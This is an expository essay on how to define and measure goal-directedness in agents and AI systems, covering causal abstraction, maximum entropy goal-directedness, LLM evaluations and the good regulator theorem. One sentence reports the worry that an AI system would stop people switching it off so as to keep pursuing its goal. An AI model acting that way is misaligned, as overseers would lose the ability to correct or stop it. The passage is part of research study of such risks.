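Their Proposition 16 helps to show where a high-level agent's changing policy comes from. If the low-level mechanisms are the laws of physics, they are the same in every context, so every part has an independent mechanism. The agent's policy can then change only because of low-level variables that the high-level model merges or leaves out. For the investor, these would include the brain states that store what she has heard about the guarantee. Her neurons follow the same laws before and after she hears the news, but the high-level model leaves out her memory, so it represents the memory's effect as a change of policy.

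*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis, develops this idea for learning programs. The low-level model describes the learning process one step at a time. In a simple case, the program chooses one of several options and receives a reward, and its next policy depends on its previous policy, that option and the reward. The high-level model describes only the stable behaviour after learning. Ånestrand calls it a *temporally abstracted model* because its arrows stand for dependencies that build up over many steps.

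Suppose one slot machine pays out 20% of the time and another pays out 80%. The program starts by choosing each with probability one half. Whenever it wins, it becomes a little more likely to choose the same machine again. It usually ends up playing the 80% machine almost every time. If the payout rates had been swapped from the start, it would usually have ended up playing the other machine.

Each update to the policy depends only on whether the program has just won, not directly on the payout rates. But the final policy does depend on the rates, so the high-level model has an arrow from the rates to the policy. Wentworth's lamp lacked this kind of arrow, which makes a choice depend on its consequences. Ånestrand already treats the policy as a mechanism in the low-level model, but there a fixed rule updates it at every step, and no arrow runs to it from the payout rates.

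The construction needs a learning process that settles on a stable policy, but not every such process produces an agent. For example, a program that drifted towards the left-hand machine whatever it paid would settle on a policy that didn't depend on the payout rates. Even the successful learner adapts only in a limited sense. If someone swapped the payout rates after it had almost stopped trying the other machine, it might take a very long time to switch.

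## Measuring how goal-directed the system is

A decision variable can respond strongly or weakly to its consequences. Suppose two mice both change direction when somebody moves the cheese, but one then reaches it 99 times in 100 and the other only 55. In the fourth step, the investigator measures such differences by calculating how much of the behaviour she can predict from a goal.

### The intentional stance and the utility function that always fits

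The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed testing for goals by prediction. An observer taking what he called the *physical stance* predicts a system's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. If she takes the *intentional stance*, she treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what its beliefs and desires make reasonable. On Dennett's view, she is justified in attributing desires to it to the extent that this helps her predict its behavior.

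*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two stances on examples from Dennett. Newton's laws predict the curved path of a falling stone, but a "desire" to reach the ground doesn't explain why the path has that shape. The intentional stance works better for AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) thinks the intentional stance is out of place for calculators but increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, for example, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

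Goal-directedness is difficult to measure because, as with the stone on the beach, any behaviour fits some utility function. An observer can always assign 1 to the exact sequence of actions she recorded and 0 to every other sequence, but she can do this only after the system has acted.

A good fit between a goal and a system's behaviour is evidence that the system has that goal only if the fit could have been poor. Orseau and colleagues compare how well a goal and a mechanical explanation account for the same behaviour. A later measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, restricts what the utility function may depend on.

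### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues describe a *device* by a rule that gives its outputs for each input, and an *agent* by the function it optimises. Any system can be described either way, so they ask which description makes the observed behaviour more probable. If the two are equally likely beforehand, Bayes's rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

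Here $M_g$ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals considered, and $M_d$ is the same average over all the mechanical rules. Each goal or rule is weighted by how plausible it was before anyone saw the behaviour. The utility function that rewards only the recorded actions is no longer a problem, because it is one of enormously many equally arbitrary functions and so gets a tiny weight.

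The method was tested on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes the best step towards it, with an unknown error rate. A device chooses each step using only its last step and what is directly ahead of it. These inputs have 24 possible combinations, so there are more than $10^{14}$ deterministic rules.

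A short case shows how the calculation works. Suppose the triangle is already moving right along a corridor and takes six more steps to the right. The red balloon is still some way ahead, and the others are all behind. If every error rate is equally likely, an agent that wants the red balloon takes six correct steps in a row with probability 1/7. Red is one of four possible goals, so $M_g$ is about $1/4 \times 1/7 = 1/28$. For a device, the situation is the same each time, but its rule is unknown. Its first step is to the right with probability 1/4. Each further step to the right makes the next one more likely, which gives

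$$M_d = \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{5} \times \tfrac{3}{6} \times \tfrac{4}{7} \times \tfrac{5}{8} \times \tfrac{6}{9} = \tfrac{1}{84}$$

The triangle is therefore an agent with probability 3/4.

This result is suspicious because a marble rolling along the corridor would make the same movements. After 25 steps the probability of an agent would be 97%, because the formula gives no special weight to the simple rule "keep going". If we gave that rule a weight of one tenth from the start, the probability after 25 steps would be under 9%. The answer depends heavily on which mechanical explanations the investigator thought of and how plausible she found them.

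The method gave sensible answers for the longer paths that Orseau and colleagues tested. The numbers below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so the lower number in each row belongs to the better explanation:

| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
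| Reaches the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The difference of 6.85 in the second row means the goal made the path about 940 times more probable than the mechanical rules did. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, so a system can be inefficient and still count as an agent. Neither explanation fits the random path well. The random path gets a 92% probability of being a device only because the method considers no other explanations.

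On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back for the green one. Treating the triangle as a device explained this path better than treating it as an agent with any single fixed goal, but treating it as an agent that occasionally changes its goal worked far better than either. A single fixed goal would also poorly explain the path of a person who turns round halfway to the shops because she has forgotten her purse.

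Orseau and colleagues also consider including every computable device, halving a device's weight for each extra bit of its description. But a device's program can itself contain a planner and a goal. Any agent is then also a device whose description is longer only by the fixed length of the planner, so the agent explanation can never be much more probable than the device explanation. They suggest penalising devices that need a lot of computing time. But the comparison doesn't count the computing time agents use for planning, so this penalty might make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they propose giving complicated goals a larger penalty too.

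### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how much better an observer can predict its decisions from a utility function than by guessing at random. This score doesn't require a list of competing mechanical explanations.

To answer this, they need to say what a goal predicts about an agent that makes mistakes. For each level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves it. A less random policy would include habits that the goal doesn't explain. Entropy is a measure of randomness, so they call the score *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, it is

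$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^* \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_{D} \left( \log \pi^*(D \mid \mathrm{pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|} \right) \right]$$

$\Pi_U$ is the set of the most random policies, one or more for each level of success. The sum is over the system's decisions $D$, where $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is what the system observes before deciding and $|D|$ is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the decision, and the second measures how well a random guess does.

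Consider a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and takes the better of the two paths 90% of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The best prediction from this goal is that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

$$0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - H(0.9) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

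where $H(0.9)$ is the entropy of a choice that goes one way 90% of the time. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always goes towards the cheese scores 1. MacDermott and colleagues' own example is a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, which scores about 0.28 bits.

A system can be predictable and still score 0. A mouse that goes right 90% of the time, regardless of where the cheese is, is as easy to predict as the first mouse. But it gets the cheese only half the time, and the most random policy with that success rate is to choose at random. Assuming that the mouse is trying to get the cheese therefore doesn't help predict its behaviour, so its score is 0. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese scores a full bit, because its behaviour depends just as closely on where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative.

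For a single decision, the most random policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])}$$

where $s$ is what the agent observes, $d$ is an option and $\beta$ is a number that describes how reliably the agent picks the better option. If $\beta$ is 0 the choice is random, and if it is very large the agent almost always picks the best option. For the 90% mouse, $\beta$ is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If we double all the utilities, $\beta$ halves and the score stays the same. The score should have this property because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary.

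When an agent makes several decisions in a row, the expected utility of an option has to include what the agent will do afterwards. The replacement for $\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]$ is

$$Q_t(d, s) = \mathbb{E}\left[ U_t + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{d'} \exp\big(\beta \, Q_{t+1}(d', s')\big) \right]$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. At the last decision, only that step's utility remains. The algorithm then goes as follows:

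1. Start with a guess for $\beta$.
2. Work backwards from the last decision to find $Q$, and from it the policy that the goal predicts.
3. Subtract the average utility of the predicted policy from the average utility that the real system gets.
4. Change $\beta$ by a small multiple of this difference, and repeat from step 2 until the difference disappears.

If the initial guess of $\beta$ for the 90% mouse is close to 0, the predicted mouse succeeds about half the time. The actual success rate is about 0.4 higher, so $\beta$ goes up. There is only one peak, so the search can't settle on a wrong answer. But the investigator must be able to run different policies in the environment, because a record of what the system did isn't enough.

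If she doesn't know the goal, she can choose some *target variables*, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and search for the utility function of those variables that gives the highest score. The targets must not include the actions themselves. If they did, some utility function would always fit, and any system without randomness would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little.

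They tested this on a grid with a cliff, where the policy was rewarded for reaching a goal region. As the region grew from one square to four, the best policy's score with respect to the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. An easier goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness, because more policies achieve it by accident. When the program instead searched for a utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so also fitted the narrower goal of reaching only those. For the one-square region, the search gave 34.3, lower than the 37.8 from the true reward. The search uses a neural network and can miss the best function, so its result is only a lower bound.

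The scores are hard to compare between tasks because they add up over decisions. The mouse that goes for the cheese 90% of the time would score 5.3 bits over ten separate choices, although its preference for cheese is no stronger than in a single choice.

Another limit is that the score depends on which utility function is used. Suppose 70% of days are dry, and Mr Jones waters his lawn only on those days. The goal of green grass predicts that he will water on dry days, but it predicts nothing on rainy days, when the grass is green whether or not he waters. His score is therefore 0.7 bits. If the utility function also includes a small cost for water, it predicts his behaviour on rainy days too, and the score rises to 1 bit.

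The rain sensor gets the same scores as Mr Jones because it waters on the same days. MEG describes behaviour only in the circumstances the investigator has measured. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also applying it after interventions, which would distinguish Mr Jones from the sensor once he has new grass. MEG does avoid the problem that arose with the investor, because nobody has to decide whether a piece of news is an observation or a change of mechanism.

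### Reaching the same states from many starting points

*Agents and Devices* and MEG both require someone to say which variables are the system's actions. Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) avoids this by treating any possible agent and everything around it as one system. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even if disturbed on the way.

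A ball in a bowl meets this definition. It rolls to the bottom from any point inside the bowl, and if somebody pushes it partway up the side, it rolls back. If the bowl is 20 centimetres across and the ball always stops within a central spot 1 centimetre across, the target is 1/400 of the area it could start from.

A tree also meets the definition, but it can cope with many more kinds of disturbance than the ball can. A seed can grow into a tree from many arrangements of soil, water and stones, and a tree that loses a branch can grow another. A ridge of clay in the ball's path would stop it short, much as the card stops the iron filings.

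A robot that puts a vase on a table may have to go round a chair, or start again if someone moves the vase. It differs from the tree in that one part of the system is mostly responsible for reaching the target, and a small change to the robot's program would make it put the vase on the windowsill just as reliably. Changing the ball's target would require reshaping the bowl.

Flint's definition is therefore wider than Wentworth's idea of an agent. It includes the ball, which has no decision variable and would have failed the third step. But it excludes some systems that settle down, such as a gas that spreads out evenly from one corner of a box. Nearly all possible arrangements of the gas's particles are spread out, so the target isn't small.

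The definition also depends on abstraction. As far as we know, the laws of physics never turn two different complete states of an isolated system into the same state. When balls from different starting points all stop at the bottom, the differences between them remain in the heat of the bowl and the air. The target is smaller than the set of starting states only if the description leaves out that heat.

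### Absent cheese, a black hole and two mice

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It supports this with variations on the mouse story, some of which MEG already handles.

MEG gives a score of 0 for any goal the system can't influence. Suppose there is no cheese in the grid. Every policy then has the same expected utility for getting cheese, so the goal predicts only random choice, and the score is 0 whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude the opposite, that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence, because even a mouse that wanders about at random is then behaving optimally.

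Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true but doesn't undermine the measure, because MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. A hungry mouse may want cheese very much when there is none around, and the investigator has to put some in the grid to find out. Replacing the mouse with a stone also gives 0, simply because a stone has only one option.

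In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard are unsure whether MacDermott and colleagues' proof covers this case, because the proof is about goals that the decision has no causal path to, and the mouse's choices do lead to different states along the way. But the definition gives a score of 0 whenever all policies have the same expected utility, whether or not there is a causal path. The score could be positive if the utility depended on how long the mouse survives, but that would be a different goal.

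The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. If every trial uses cheddar, "get cheddar" and "get cheese" predict the same behaviour and get the same score. An investigator can offer the mouse some brie to distinguish them, but there will always be finer distinctions that she hasn't tested. This limits how precisely she can identify the goal. It affects the score less, because a mouse that reliably goes to the cheddar is highly goal-directed under either description.

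A related problem is that behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals. A mouse that keeps going left when the cheese is on the right may dislike cheese, or it may like cheese and be wrong about where it is. As Levine notes, many pairs of goal and world model fit the same behaviour, so behaviour can't determine both without further assumptions.

The last variation has two mice and one piece of cheese. The mice decide simultaneously, and each sees what the other decides, so the graph contains a loop and the usual formulas for acyclic graphs don't apply. Game theory has methods for such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard say the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

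Part of this difficulty comes from the example's setup. Neither mouse can respond to a decision the other is making at the same instant. If each responds to what the other did a moment earlier, the graph of their actions has no loop. The investigator can then treat the second mouse's policy as part of the environment and measure the first in the usual way. She won't learn from this how the first mouse would respond to a different rival. She may also be misled if she watches only a few steps, since a mouse that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing. The objection therefore applies to predicting how agents adapt to one another, but not to measuring one agent against a known opponent.

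Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and a model of it, not a property of the system alone. Researchers who proposed these measures already hold views close to this. Orseau and colleagues call theirs a "relative definition", and MacDermott and colleagues say their score depends heavily on the choice of variables. The score depends on a frame, just as the boundary does, but this doesn't make the score arbitrary.

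Rajcic and Søgaard instead suggest watching systems in realistic simulations for features such as persistence. But an investigator can't say that a system persists without saying what it persists *in*, so she still has to describe a goal.

### What a system can do and what it does

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that measures like MEG confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. Suppose a mouse always goes where it smells cheese, but its sense of smell is right only 60% of the time. If we use the cheese's true position as the observation, the mouse scores about 0.03 bits, almost the same as a mouse that doesn't care about cheese. If we use the smell instead, it scores one bit, because it always makes the best choice given what it smells. But this works only if we know what the mouse can smell, and it doesn't help with an agent that is bad at planning.

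Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure ability separately. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal. If $R$ is a system's reward on a task, the score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

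where "full use" means the best that a system with the same capabilities could do. The mouse with the poor sense of smell scores 1, because it does as well as its nose allows.

In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of its choice. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement is slightly wrong. To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of the same size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

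Suppose there are four blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. If a model's measuring skill would let it reach 16.8 on average but its towers average only 16.2, its score is $1.2 / 1.8$, or about 0.67. (The figures for the model are invented.)

In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions it had to build the towers itself, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, even with five blocks or fewer. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first part of a larger task. Claude 3.7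 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little.

The score is reliable only if the separate tests capture every ability the full task needs. If combining several skills is itself a skill, a model that lacks it could score low even while fully using its other abilities. Everitt and colleagues report that their results differ from the ordinary decline in performance as a conversation gets longer, which rules out one explanation of this kind. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the simulated environment's responses. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models that have since replaced the eight tested.

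### Behaviour or internal structure

All the scores so far are based on a system's behaviour. Adam Shimi has argued that this is the right approach and that goal-directedness should depend only on behaviour. He reasons that people want to know whether an AI is goal-directed because they want to know whether it will be safe and useful, which depends only on its behaviour. If two systems behave identically but only one counts as goal-directed, the concept can't help predict what people care about.

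A commenter replied that this doesn't follow. Whether a patient feels hot depends only on her temperature, but the infection that raised her temperature is not a temperature. In the same way, a goal may be an internal cause of behaviour. The commenter also pointed out that the concept has to work for people, since asking "Will this AI do what humans want?" presupposes that humans want things. Wanting is less obviously just a matter of behaviour, since a man may spend thirty years wanting to apologise to his brother and never do it.

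Shimi accepted most of the criticism of his argument, but not the conclusion that he was wrong. He came to see the opposing view as the claim that specifying which behaviour matters may require looking inside the system. He still disagreed with it, but said he had no conclusive arguments.

The dispute is partly about whether "behaviour" means only what a system has done so far or also what it would do in every possible situation. Mr Jones and the rain sensor may have behaved identically so far, but they would behave differently in some situations. Nobody can observe every situation, so looking inside a system could help to predict what it would do in the unobserved ones. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* distinguishes systems that represent a goal state and plan how to reach it from systems whose policy merely tends to bring that state about. The two kinds could behave alike in familiar surroundings.

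In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) try to find signs of goal-directedness inside neural networks. They compare two ways of producing a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. A stricter version uses only *sparse* reward functions, which give almost no reward in most states, because an agent has to plan further ahead to do well on them. Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate the ratio.

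The first tests used small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed where it was, which random policies did more often than optimal ones. The next tests used copies of a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, trained on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or word fragment) in an answer, and others from only one, chosen at random. A classifier given the copies' *activations*, the numbers inside a network as it processes text, learned to distinguish the two kinds. It also correctly ordered models trained on a different set of problems by how many tokens they had learned from, placing those that had learned from ten in the middle.

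This shows that the way a model was trained leaves a trace in its activations, but not that the trace is a goal. Training on one fragment per answer is only loosely similar to a sparse reward. Xu and Rivera, who call the evidence preliminary, didn't independently check that these models were more goal-directed.

Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally to looking for goals inside a system. Different systems may pursue the same goal by different means, so a classifier trained on some systems may fail on others. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may have learned to look for something yellow, which amounts to looking for cheese only because of the mouse's surroundings.

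They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tried to tell from each network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which task it had learned. They did no better than chance, and infer that networks don't encode goals directly. But this is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, who used activations rather than weights. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal, any more than a pocket calculator does.

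*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches. The researchers gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and told it to reach a goal square. The model made more wrong moves in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Its behaviour alone would make it seem less goal-directed in a harder maze, even though the goal was the same.

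Some mazes also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The goal in the instructions doesn't predict these detours. A utility function with a small bonus for keys would fit better, though the model may have learned that keys in mazes are usually useful.

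Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from its activations. They recovered a rough map with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. We can therefore compare a move with the model's map as well as with the real maze. A move that is wrong in the real maze may be right on the map, in which case the error is in the map rather than in the model's goal.

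The comparison depends on how well the reconstruction captures what the model uses. The whole maze is in the prompt, so its layout could be recoverable from the activations even if the model didn't use it. The classifiers also needed non-linear maps, which can do some of the computation themselves, as the experiments with untrained networks showed. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one. In the maze, an investigator could change the activations that seem to encode the goal's position, without changing the prompt, and see whether the model heads for the new square.

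## Testing generality across environments

The scores from the fourth step apply only to the circumstances in which the investigator measured the system. In the fifth step, she changes those circumstances to test for generality. This can mean that the system reaches its goal in many environments by behaving differently in them, or that the high-level model keeps making correct predictions in many environments.

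Either can be true without the other. Arithmetic describes a pocket calculator equally well on a mountain and in an office, but the calculator has no goal that it reaches by different means in the two places. Conversely, suppose a model of a mouse includes only two actions, left and right, and someone puts a low wall across both paths. If the mouse climbs the wall and gets the cheese, it has reached its goal by new behaviour, but the model has failed because it doesn't include climbing. Wentworth's sentence seems to require both, since the system that has to operate across environments is the goal-directed one in the high-level model. The investigator therefore has to check whether the mouse gets the cheese and repeat the test with $\tau$ and $\omega$ in each new environment.

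### Why one environment is not enough

A mouse that always turns left appears to seek cheese if the cheese is always on the left. It succeeds every time, so its maximum entropy goal-directedness is the full 1 bit. If the cheese is on the left and right equally often, the same mouse succeeds half the time and scores 0. It behaves the same way in both experiments, but only the second can show that it ignores the cheese.

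Repeating the first experiment would not help, just as extra open tables did not help with the iron filings. If a coin toss decides which side the cheese is on each time, a mouse that ignores the cheese has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it ten times in a row. If the investigator alternated the sides instead, a mouse with a habit of alternating could find the cheese every time without caring about it.

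In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah argues that goal-directedness matters because it lets people predict what a system will do in new situations. He compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses minimax, which searches ahead for the best move under the rules it is given, and the other looks up its move in a table that lists every position. Both play the same moves under the normal rules. If someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, while the table program keeps making lines of three. Assuming that a program is trying to win therefore predicts the minimax program's behaviour under both sets of rules, but predicts the table program's behaviour only under the original rules.

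Shah is interested in AI risk. People worry that an AI system would stop them from switching it off, because it couldn't achieve its goal once it was off. This is a prediction about a situation the system may never have been in.

Dennett's intentional stance doesn't justify such a prediction. In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), Shah points out that if "agent" just means a system whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts, we can still ask why it should keep doing so in situations nobody has observed. He thinks the answer has to come from elsewhere, such as the system's inner workings or the kinds of solution its training tends to produce. jbkjr replies that one can require an intentional model to predict behaviour in new situations as well as old ones, but agrees that a reason to expect this requires further assumptions about the system's inner workings, and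 Shah accepts that.

An investigator therefore has two ways to gain confidence about untested environments. She can test as many different environments as possible, or she can find something inside the system that explains its success in the ones she has tested.

### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious version of the first approach counts every environment that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure is

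$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, treated as a policy.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward is limited.
- $K(\mu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The program runs on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*.
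- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that an average can't weight them all equally.

Suppose there were only three environments, with the invented values below. One mouse always turns left and the other learns from experience. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

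| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Reward if it always turns left | Reward if it learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese always on the left | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Cheese always on the right | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A light shows the side | 7 bits | 1/128 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The mouse that always turns left scores about 0.066 overall, and the learner scores about 0.119. The learner does slightly worse in the first environment because it needs some trials to find out where the cheese is.

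One objection is that the measure can't be computed, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of every input. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* suggests replacing $K$ with Leonid Levin's complexity measure, which also accounts for how long the program runs.

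The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Suppose "cheese always on the left" is a one-bit program on the chosen machine and the other two environments need 20 bits each. The first environment now has a weight of 1/2, and the others have almost none. The mouse that always turns left scores about 0.5 and the learner about 0.45, so the ranking has reversed. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows more generally that the choice of machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment.

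Legg and Hutter rely on the fact that changing the universal machine changes the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits. But if that number is 20, an environment's weight can change by a factor of about a million. They suggest restricting the choice, for example to the universal machine with the fewest internal states. This would at least stop people from choosing a machine to suit the agent they prefer.

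Two further problems matter more for deciding whether a physical system is an agent. The environment supplies the reward, so the measure captures how well a system would achieve goals set from outside, not whether it has a goal of its own. The agent is also outside the environment, so nothing in $\mu$ can damage it or slow it down. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure.

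Orseau and Ring's 2012 proposal is an embedded version of this measure that treats the agent as a collection of bits. Someone chooses a program of limited length and places it in the world at the start, and the world computes it from then on. At each step the environment returns an observation and the program that will act next, which may differ from the previous one. The score is the expected utility of everything that follows. A program that runs too slowly or gets overwritten therefore scores lower, without any separate rule about time or safety.

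This definition removes the boundary between agent and world, but it scores the initial bits rather than anything that lasts. A program that started a well-aimed avalanche and was then destroyed by it could score very highly. The definition specifies which bits are best to put into the world, but not whether the world contains an agent afterwards.

### The good regulator theorem

Instead of testing a system in every environment, we can examine its internal structure. A system that succeeds in many environments might need a world model, a structure from which one can predict the effects of its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models that predict what follows an action.

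Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby seemed to have proved the connection in their 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimizing its entropy. The theorem is that at least one of the best regulators always gives the same response whenever the system is in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed rule as a model of the system.

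Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the rule can be trivial. Suppose a photographer wants the light in her darkroom to be the same every day. The state is the weather outside, and she responds by boarding up the window. The light never varies, so she is a perfect regulator. But she responds the same way to every kind of weather, so nobody could learn anything about the weather from the board.

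Wentworth proposed a repair in 2021. The regulator first receives some information about the system and has to store what it needs before it learns which of many tasks it will face. Once it learns the task, it chooses a response using only what it stored.

Suppose a woman reads a weather forecast in the morning and writes a note to herself. In the afternoon, when she has forgotten the forecast, someone offers her a bet on whether it will rain tomorrow. If the bet is always at even odds, the note only has to record whether rain is more likely than not, so forecasts of 60% and 90% can produce the same note. If the odds vary, the note has to distinguish them. A ticket that costs 75p and pays £1 if it rains is worth buying at 90% but not at 60%. For any two forecasts, some price makes the ticket worth buying under one but not the other. With enough possible bets, the note has to contain the exact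 probability of rain.

The argument generalises to systems with more than two states. If the tasks are varied enough, a regulator can do as well as possible only if what it stores determines the probability of every state, given what it observed. It may also store more, such as the whole text of the forecast. The repair therefore depends on generality. The photographer has only one task, and a board is enough for it, so she doesn't need a model of the weather.

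### One goal in changed environments

Richens and Everitt prove a related result about causes. They consider an agent with one goal that has to keep making good decisions after interventions on its environment. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise in the new conditions. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't experiment by making random decisions, so to assess the patients well from the start, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

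The theorem is that if an agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions determine the causal graph, and the probabilities in it, for all the variables that affect its utility. The changes are *local interventions* and random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters one variable without making it depend on another. The proof involves finding the mixture at which the agent changes its decision.

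Suppose a woman carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50%, and an investigator wants to know how likely she thinks rain is on an ordinary day. He tells her that with probability $q$ he will turn on a rain machine over her street, and that otherwise he will leave the weather alone. If the ordinary chance of rain is $p$, the total chance is

$$q + (1 - q)\,p$$

If she starts carrying the umbrella when $q$ passes 0.375, $p$ must be 0.2, because $0.375 + 0.625 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. The investigator can then tell her that he has forced the air pressure down, and repeat the experiment. If she now switches at about 0.17, she puts the chance of rain at 40%, so she treats low pressure as a cause of rain. If she thought rain caused low pressure and not the reverse, forcing the pressure down would not change her switching point.

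An agent that makes slightly worse decisions yields an approximate model, which may miss weak causal connections. For small losses of utility, the model's error grows in proportion to the loss. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after such changes. Richens and Everitt tested how the errors depended on the agents' losses by applying the method to simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables.

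This is close to generality in Wentworth's sense because the goal stays the same while the environment changes. But the proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. The theorem therefore covers someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, since that doesn't affect the rain, but not Mr Jones, whose watering changes the grass. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like his because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof. Until someone proves this, the theorem leaves out the systems that Wentworth's formula is about.

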